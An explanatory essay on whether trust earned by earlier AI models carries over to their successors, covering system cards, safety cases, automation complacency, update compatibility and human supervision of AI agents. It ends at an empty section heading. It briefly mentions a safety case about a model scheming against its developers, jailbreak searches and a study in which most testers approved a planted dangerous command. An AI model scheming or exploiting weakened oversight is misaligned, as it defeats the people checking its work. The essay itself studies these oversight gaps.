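# How trust earned by earlier AI models carries over to their successors

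## What does it mean for a new AI model to inherit trust?

AI developers replace their models often, sometimes within weeks. People who have used one model (the predecessor) for months without serious harm tend to examine its replacement (the successor) less closely than they would an unfamiliar product. Their confidence in the successor is called inherited trust because it is based on how the predecessor behaved in use, not on tests of the successor. Some inherited trust is sensible and some is mistaken. To tell which is which, we first need to define some terms, because people use "the model", "the new version" and even "trust" to mean several different things.

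### What changes when a model changes

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, usually in ways it has learned from data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and concluded that neither "AI model" nor "AI system" has a clear, consistent definition. They propose defining a model as its architecture (the design of the network) plus its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines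 several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In post-training, which can continue after release, they refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. A new generation generally means a new pre-training run or a marked rise in capability, and a minor version generally means further post-training of an existing model, though people use both terms loosely. A system change alters the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, the filters that block harmful requests or answers, or the tools and accounts that the model can use, without changing the model's weights.

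Version numbers sometimes match how much a model has changed, but they are a poor guide. In OpenAI's case they match fairly well. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra introduces the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive releases from each of four families of small open models, and found that Qwen2 scored 51.3% on a truthfulness test while Qwen2.5, at the same nominal size, scored 24.7%. Even reordering the training data can produce a substantially different model, according to Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025).

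System changes can matter as much and are easier to miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone and reserves Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. Anyone who trusts Fable 5.1 to block a dangerous request is partly trusting its filters, and that part of the trust does not transfer to Mythos 5.1. The model behind a name can also change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the label "deepseek-chat", which developers use to call a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

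### Model A and Model B

Suppose a company uses Model A to process suppliers' invoices. The model reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a payment, which an employee approves. Over several months, Model A completes 30,000 tasks. Auditors later check every task and find no serious failures, which the company defines as payments to the wrong party or leaks of confidential data.

The company then replaces A with Model B, from the same developer. B is more capable, and can settle disputed invoices that A had to pass to staff. It also has wider permissions, and can release payments without approval and edit suppliers' bank details. So both the model and the system around it have changed. A's clean record over 30,000 tasks is good evidence that A seldom fails at its own work. How much that record tells us about B is partly a statistical question, and the number of tasks alone does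 not settle it. None of those tasks involved money leaving the company without a human decision.

### The evidence people have about a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A tester might give it a programming task, or ask it for help with a weapon to see whether it refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. This is one reason months of ordinary use are useful evidence.

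A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. One stated purpose of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is to explain whether and how the model changes the company's latest overall risk assessment. A card of this kind therefore partly reports how a new model differs from models the developer has already judged.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists field data and comparisons with other systems as possible evidence, so a successor's case can legitimately include its predecessor's history. But the case has to specify what it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability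 to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. Without knowing this, nobody can tell whether the case would still hold for a successor with new tools.

Scrutiny is the effort people spend looking for faults, before release and in use, through tests, outside review and monitoring. A track record is what people know of a system's behaviour in past use, including how closely anyone looked for failures. That detail matters because 30,000 audited invoices and 30,000 invoices that nobody reread may both show no known failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour that departs from what people intended, does not establish reliability across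 settings.

### Trust, reliance and deserving to be trusted

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) distinguishes between trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which people conflate in everyday speech. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Reliance is a decision or action that takes the system's output into account. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that justifies trusting it.

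How much people trust a system may not match how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) cites people who claim to trust an AI system and then act as if they did not. In the invoice example, suppose the company cut its checking staff while A was doing well. A clerk with 400 of B's payments to review by evening will let most of them through, whatever the clerk believes about B. The company's reliance on A has carried over to B, and a survey of staff attitudes would not detect it.

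Whether the trust is deserved is a separate question. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), sociologists tend to call trust justified if the trusted party did not betray it. The paper adopts a stricter test, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. It also ties trust to a "contract", meaning a particular thing that people expect the system to do.

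Suppose model B, the successor to A, runs for a year without a serious failure. By the sociologists' test, the company's trust in B was justified. By the stricter test, the company may just have been lucky, because its confidence came from A's record. That record warrants trust in B only to the extent that it reflects something the two models share, such as a training method or a set of safeguards. A also earned that trust only for preparing payments for approval, so neither model had earned trust for releasing them when B took over.

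### Whose trust carries over

Users, here the company's employees, are the people who check outputs. They risk automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risks warrant because it has worked well so far. This habit can continue with a new version. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting a system even when an update makes it worse.

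Developers decide which tests to repeat on a new model. When a conclusion about that model relies on an earlier judgement, doubts about the judgement weaken the conclusion too. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it may omit laborious studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not push the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. It also judged the risk of Opus 5 acting against human intentions partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Opus 5 was not more capable overall, and tests of it showed no new concerning properties, so Anthropic kept the rating at very low. Less than six weeks later, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made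 it less certain.

Critics have objected to larger omissions. In a March 2026 forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, they pointed out that OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro. They thought Pro was likely the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and they knew of no safety evaluations of it.

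According to Fan and colleagues, organisations often keep using a model family's trust benchmark scores in purchasing reviews and dashboards after the model has changed. In their sample, scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points from one release to the next, compared with the roughly 2 points expected from chance alone, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. They tested models of at most 12 billion parameters and used adapted versions of most of the tests, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a new model will keep its predecessor's scores.

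Outside readers also tire of long and frequent system cards. In June 2026, one regular reviewer, faced with a 319-page document, decided in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to "gloss over the things that did not much change". By September, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the same reviewer was focusing on what had changed because the cards had become so frequent. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the model a provider serves is the one it evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an external party verify this.

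For Model B, the work that people might skip includes:

- employees' reading of individual payments, and the full audit that made A's record worth something;
- the developer's evaluations for dangerous capabilities, if A scored far below the level of concern;
- slow or expensive studies, such as trials with human participants and attacks by outside experts;
- tests of B with its new permissions, which no test of A would have covered;
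- a fresh check of filters and alarms that the developer tuned to A's behaviour;
- the company's purchasing and security review, on the ground that the supplier is the same;
- a regulator's or customer's request for a revised safety case.

These omissions can reinforce one another. Employees may check B less carefully because they assume the developer tested it thoroughly. The developer may have tested B lightly because it counts on employees to approve payments, even though B's new permissions have removed that safeguard.

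### The case for inheriting some trust

The strict position is that nothing carries over untested. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take part in improving themselves, holds that a property verified in one version "must be reassessed" when later versions inherit or transform its changes. The principle is hard to fault, but repeating every test in full for every release would take a great deal of computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That search would take a single A100 about 80 years, and it was only part of the model's testing.

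Releases also come quickly. Anthropic published four system cards in twelve weeks in 2026: one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, one for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June (*System Card*, 2026), one for Opus 5 on 24 July and one for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra under an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Time for scrutiny is limited, and repeating a test that B will almost certainly pass leaves less of it for examining B's power to release money. A developer that deliberately carries over some trust, and records where, can concentrate on where the two models differ.

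The better argument for inheritance is that a predecessor's record is evidence about its successor. Treating B as the product of an unknown maker would ignore what people have learned about the developer's methods and the kinds of mistake its models make. The inference is strong when two products share their weights. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model is the same. The inference is weaker for a successor with different weights, and it can be wrong. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, so anyone who relied on the older models' record would have been slightly too confident.

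A developer can also use the predecessor's record to test the new model, without relying on the predecessor's good reputation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations with a recently deployed model, stripped of identifying details. Researchers keep the opening of each conversation, have the candidate model write the next reply, and look for misbehaviour. OpenAI similarly used the pattern of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. The company in the example could run B on A's 30,000 invoices and compare the results. This would test B at A's job, but it would reveal much less about how B handles suppliers' bank details, because A never had permission to touch them.

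## Do people check less once an automated system has worked well?

The employee who approves Model A's payments is watching a machine that almost never fails, a kind of job psychologists have studied for decades. Their experiments, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, show that busy people miss many failures of a machine that has worked steadily and are especially likely to miss the first one. It is much less certain that each further success makes people check less, though people often draw that conclusion from the experiments.

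### Steady machines and busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated monitor checked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the monitor missed. The monitor's detection rate stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

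After about 20 minutes, people using a monitor whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When watching the system was the only task, the difference vanished and everyone detected failures very efficiently. Some of the constant monitors performed poorly throughout, so a good record can't be the whole explanation, and predictability seems to matter too.

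In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency mainly by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the one the machine seems to be handling to those that nobody else will do. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to follow a machine's advice without properly weighing other information. They found it in teams as well as individuals, so a second clerk reading A's payments may add less protection than the company expects.

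Some experts, such as pilots, show the effect. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on an aircraft. Correct advice from an automated aid improved the pilots' decisions considerably, but when the advice was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A wrong aid did more harm when it recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

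Other results fit less well with the idea that people check less after a good record. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected failures at mostly similar rates across the three levels, and eye tracking showed that they spread their attention about equally. If they had checked according to each display's record, they would have watched the 95% display less and caught fewer of its failures. Heavier workload made detection worse. People also overlooked the automation's missed events about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, perhaps because a false alarm gives them something to look at. The researchers concluded that people watching several displays tend to form one level of trust for the whole system. If that holds for AI products, a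 reliable function could lead people to trust an unreliable one in the same product.

### The first failure

People tend to handle a machine's first failure much worse than its later ones, a pattern that researchers call the first-failure effect. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey measured it in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

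The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid again gave no alarm three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single failure during the work had brought the first group almost level with the second.

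Seeing the aid fail before they depended on it helped the students, but only with the kind of failure they had seen. For the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. By then all of them had seen the aid miss alarms. They had learned not to rely on it to raise every alarm, but most still believed its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, false diagnoses during training improved the checking of diagnoses but not of alarms. A company that planted wrong amounts among A's invoices would probably train its clerks to catch wrong amounts, but it could not count on them to notice a changed bank account.

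These results also fit poorly with the 2019 finding that people trust a system as a whole, though the two studies used different tasks and measures. One varied how reliable several displays were, and the other varied which function of a single aid had failed. Neither is enough to conclude that doubts about one function of an AI model will spread to the rest.

Bahner and colleagues could not say whether a longer run of successes makes people check even less. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested this directly with 88 engineering students and a similar simulation. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many in each group of 22 accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

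| Earlier experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen it fail | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

Of the students who had seen a failure, 4.5% followed the wrong advice, compared with 20.4% of the others. The length of the run without failures made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen a failure, the error rate was lower after 20 successes than after 5, but the numbers are too small to conclude that long experience helps. They are still evidence against the simple idea that people check less with every success. Students without an early failure looked at 92.0% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, students with one looked at 97.4%, and neither figure changed significantly over two hours. However, the students had been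 warned to check everything, and two hours in a laboratory is a poor substitute for months of office work.

One early failure cut the students' trust ratings sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up the loss, but their checking stayed near its maximum throughout, even after the ratings had recovered. This matters because much of the newer research on AI measures only ratings. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch an AI classifier label 14 images with at most one mistake, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore earn different levels of trust, but the study doesn't show whether people would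 have checked the next image more carefully.

People can also open the right information without checking it properly. Of the 11 students in the 2010 experiment who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow when the flow was much too low. If a clerk checked documents this way, a log of which ones the clerk opened would make the check look complete.

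The kind of failure also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people used a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures hurt performance, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. If Model A matched an invoice to the wrong supplier, it would be failing in this more harmful way, because the clerk would see a payment that looked like all the others.

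### Is checking less a mistake?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they argued that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of "poor systems design". Attention is limited, so checking one thing means not checking another, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens between checks. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if the person checked less than they should have, and we can't judge that without a standard for how much checking is best.

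A simple version of such a standard compares the cost of a check with the loss that it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *d* the chance that a clerk who reads it spots the error, *L* the loss from a wrong payment and *c* the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose reading a payment costs the company $2, a wrong payment costs it $10,000, and clerks spot eight errors in ten. Reading every payment then pays for itself only if more than one payment in 4,000 is wrong. If A makes fewer errors than that, the company is right to read only a sample, and a clerk who skips most payments is not being careless. But the company learns the error rate mainly by checking. A full audit showed that A's rate was low, but nobody has measured B's, and nobody will if the company stops checking.

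*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* bears on this objection. It describes an attempt to work out the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, and to compare it with data from earlier experiments. Unlike in the invoice example, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others, which supports the complaint about them. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The researchers took this as evidence that complacency did not cause the poor monitoring.

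The spacecraft experiments come closer to meeting the objection because the researchers specified in advance which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. Students in the 2008 experiment looked at about 60% of those readings on average. Those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 49% while the aid was still working, and those who caught the error had looked at 89%. They had all received a warning to cross-check, so by the standard of their instructions many of them checked too little. By the stricter standard it is unclear whether they did, because they also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a signal on the screen, and the researchers did not calculate how much full checking would have hurt their performance on those tasks.

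Some people also check more when the automated system can do more without approval. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which one aid carried out repairs by itself unless the operator vetoed them. People using it spent longer on cross-checking than people whose aid only recommended actions. This is encouraging for Model B, which can release payments on its own, but the veto had a fixed time window, so the two groups were under different time pressure, which may have affected the result.

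The objection is weakest for the students who looked but did not take in what they were looking at. They spent the time a check takes and gained nothing from it, which is not a sensible way to divide attention.

### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Their developers can record what users do on a larger scale than any laboratory can. The largest published example is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

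Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Without this second trend, the first would look like complacency. Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of method, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The news site The Decoder played down the second trend, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

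There are good reasons to be cautious about either reading. Interruptions are a poor measure of how often users find faults. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Claude itself classified these reasons. The experienced users were also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience may have left well before then. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also simply reflect people finding a setting they had wanted from the start.

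The most important gap is that nobody counted the agent's mistakes and measured what share of them users caught, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues did this for their automated monitor. Without those figures, researchers can't tell whether a user has correctly learned that an agent is reliable or has stopped paying attention.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases, but it should have dipped if people had gone back to short, closely supervised tasks whenever a new model arrived. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. Many individuals may still have become more careful for a while after a release, because the figure combines many users and covers only the most extreme turns. Experiments in which a system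 changes version can test this much better.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a count of missed failures. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the vendor replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

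This is the strongest evidence so far that people supervising an AI agent check less as harmless requests pile up, and it conflicts with the flat results of the 2010 experiment. But the tasks were very different. The students had a handful of alarms to investigate and were explicitly told to verify each one, while the testers faced a stream of requests that they could dismiss with a click. Boredom or tiredness could explain the decline as well as trust could. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so *L* in the formula above was close to zero for them, and they had little reason to read closely. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check.

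Figures from ordinary use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which users are right to approve. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so they still exercise some judgement, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off.

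If reviewers catch 13.6% of wrong payments instead of 80%, reading every payment is worth the cost to the invoice company only if more than about one in 680 is wrong. Poor checking therefore makes less checking look reasonable, but the company would do better to improve the check. Anthropic responded to this problem by replacing the user's approval with an automated check, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Approval rates after that date will partly reflect the new default, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

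### When an organisation gets used to success

In May 2015, a train nearly hit a team of railway workers near Doncaster, England. They had walked back from their work site that morning while trains were running, without incident, and assumed they could do the same after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. The consultancy Aerossurance recounts the case from a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which found "complacency and over familiarity" to be the most common factor in track-worker incidents since 2005, present in 75% of them. Aerossurance warns that investigators may use "complacency" as a convenient label. It prefers safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to ask whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it.

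The second possibility is central to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the best-known study of success in a large organisation. In it, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The designers had expected the rings to suffer no damage in flight, but engineers found damage from the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the rings could tolerate more damage than they had suffered, and classed the risk as acceptable. When the engineers found further damage after later flights, they analysed and accepted it in much the same way.

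Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something that its earlier standards would have ruled out. Unlike the people in the laboratory experiments, the engineers kept checking, and they knew a great deal about the damage. But they compared each flight with earlier ones that had returned safely, so their standard gradually loosened. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and its managers overruled them after NASA challenged the advice. The same drift could occur in a series of AI models if developers judged each one only against the last. Each step might look small and well documented even as the total change became large.

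Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this mechanism in experiments published in 2008. They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and escaped harm by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage. Their estimate of the odds had not improved, but the odds felt less threatening to them.

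Human checking affects what goes into a track record. Suppose a clerk happens to notice that Model A has matched an invoice to the wrong supplier, and stops the payment. The company counts a serious failure only when a payment reaches the wrong party, so it records the task as a success. Model B can pay without approval, so the same error would send the money to the wrong supplier.

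## What happens to people's reliance when the system is updated?

A person who works with an AI system for months learns when to accept its answers and when to check them. An update can make that knowledge outdated. Even a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions if its new mistakes are in the kinds of answers that people no longer check. People often fail to notice that the system has changed.

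### A better model and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge, and so decide who should join a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

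Suppose a doctor uses a system that assesses 1,000 patients and makes 50 mistakes, all about younger people. The doctor accepts every prediction about elderly patients and checks the rest, catching four mistakes in five, so 10 remain. After an update, the system makes only 20 mistakes per 1,000 patients, but they all concern elderly patients. If the doctor still checks only the predictions about younger patients, all 20 go uncorrected. The doctor and system together now make twice as many mistakes as before, even though the system alone makes 60% fewer. The doctor also still spends time checking predictions about younger patients, which no longer contain any mistakes.

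Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score. If *h*₁ is the old system and *h*₂ the new one, then

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases that both get right) ÷ (cases that *h*₁ gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors. In the invented example, the old system was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is 0.979. The score is this high even though the update doubled the team's mistakes. It is also the lowest score possible with these two accuracies, because the new system makes only 20 mistakes, and all of them are on patients the old system got right. When both systems are very reliable, the score will always be close to 1, so it is little help in judging whether people are checking the cases where the new mistakes occur.

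The researchers also define a narrower condition that does account for this. An update is "locally compatible" with a user if the new system is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. A developer with many users usually can't know what each of them trusts, so the researchers fall back on the general score. But the invoice company knows which payments its clerks have stopped reading, and it could count Model B's new errors among those payments.

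Bansal and colleagues built an online game to test whether incompatible updates hurt. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead get the right answer from a calculator, but this earned them nothing. Someone who always accepted Marvin's advice would break even on average, so workers could make money only by learning when to trust it.

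Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares, and their performance improved. Others got an equally accurate update that made mistakes on objects Marvin used to judge correctly. These workers did worse than those who kept the 80% version because they had to learn a new pattern of errors, though their performance later stabilised.

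The workers learned after every decision whether it had been right. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient has returned to hospital, and a clerk who approves a wrong payment may never hear about it, so I expect recovery to take longer outside the game. But Marvin's mistakes in the game followed an unusually regular pattern. If a real system's mistakes are scattered, people can learn less about when it goes wrong, so an update would disrupt less of what they know.

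Ordinary training does little to prevent such disruption. For three tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans), the researchers trained a model on 200 examples and then a replacement on 5,000. Every replacement performed better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At 0.40, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. These were small models, and 25 times as much data is a drastic update, so the figures are a poor guide to how much large commercial models change between versions.

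Their remedy is to change what the new model is penalised for in training. The usual penalty, or loss, depends only on the new model's own errors. They add a term for errors that the old model did not make:

*L*c = *L* + *λ* × *D*

Here *L* is the usual loss, *D* is the same loss counted only for cases that the old model got right, and *λ* sets the weight given to compatibility. Up to a point, raising *λ* made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that accuracy suffered. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but this pushes it to copy the old one's mistakes too. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

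### Do people notice an update?

Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so users may have to notice the change themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether users can. They asked 252 people to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War with the help of a facial recognition search. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the software randomly used either a 2017 model or a considerably better one from 2021, without telling the person which.

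From the second search on, participants had to say whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, even though the old model returned 378 results on average, the new one returned only 20, and the screen showed the number of results for both searches. Participants said the model had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it hadn't.

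The better model also improved people's results only modestly. The share of available correct matches that they found rose from 56.1% to 62.6%, and they made false matches about as often as before. They rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, so they had some sense of its quality from the results.

With the new model, people compared about one fewer pair of photographs per search and finished about 17 seconds sooner, but this may be because they had far fewer results to look through. When people *believed* that the model had changed, they scrolled through about two more results but made no more comparisons and spent no more time, so suspecting an update hardly made them more careful. However, they had used the models for only a few minutes and had little trust in either to carry over.

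Mohanty and colleagues then followed ten regular users of a Civil War photo website who already knew the old model. For two weeks, these users could switch between the old and new models. The site labelled the models as old and new but did not explain the difference. Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. They formed conflicting theories of what had changed. One thought that the new model could read words tagged on the photographs, and some felt that the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Ten volunteers are too few to generalise from, but the study suggests one benefit of keeping the old model available, since one user found a face in second place in its results that was missing from the new model's results.

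*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested what happens when people know about an update and can see that the system's reasoning has changed. People made 15 decisions with an AI model, were told that the model was being updated, and then made 15 more. Within each experiment, everyone received the same recommendations after the update, but the explanations differed. Each explanation highlighted the two facts that had counted most towards the recommendation. Some people saw the same two facts that the old model would have highlighted. For others, one or both were usually different.

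In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, and in two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. In all three, changing the model's explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers agreed with the model. It did affect how much people said they trusted the model, but only in the loan experiments, where people had some idea of what a sensible explanation looks like. Stated trust rose when the explanations switched from the borrower's home state to income or credit score, and fell when they switched the other way. The effect was clearest among people who had correctly learned the old model's patterns.

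So after an update, people could report less trust in a survey while still following the system's advice as much as before. But agreement is a rough measure of reliance, because participants gave their own answer before seeing the model's, and some would have agreed with it anyway. Every group also received an update, so the experiments can't show whether the announcement itself made people more or less careful.

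The people who noticed the biggest changes in the explanations also tended to think the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people assume an update is an improvement because companies advertise new versions of their products that way. If so, people may trust a successor partly because of its predecessor's record and partly because it is new.

### Update opacity

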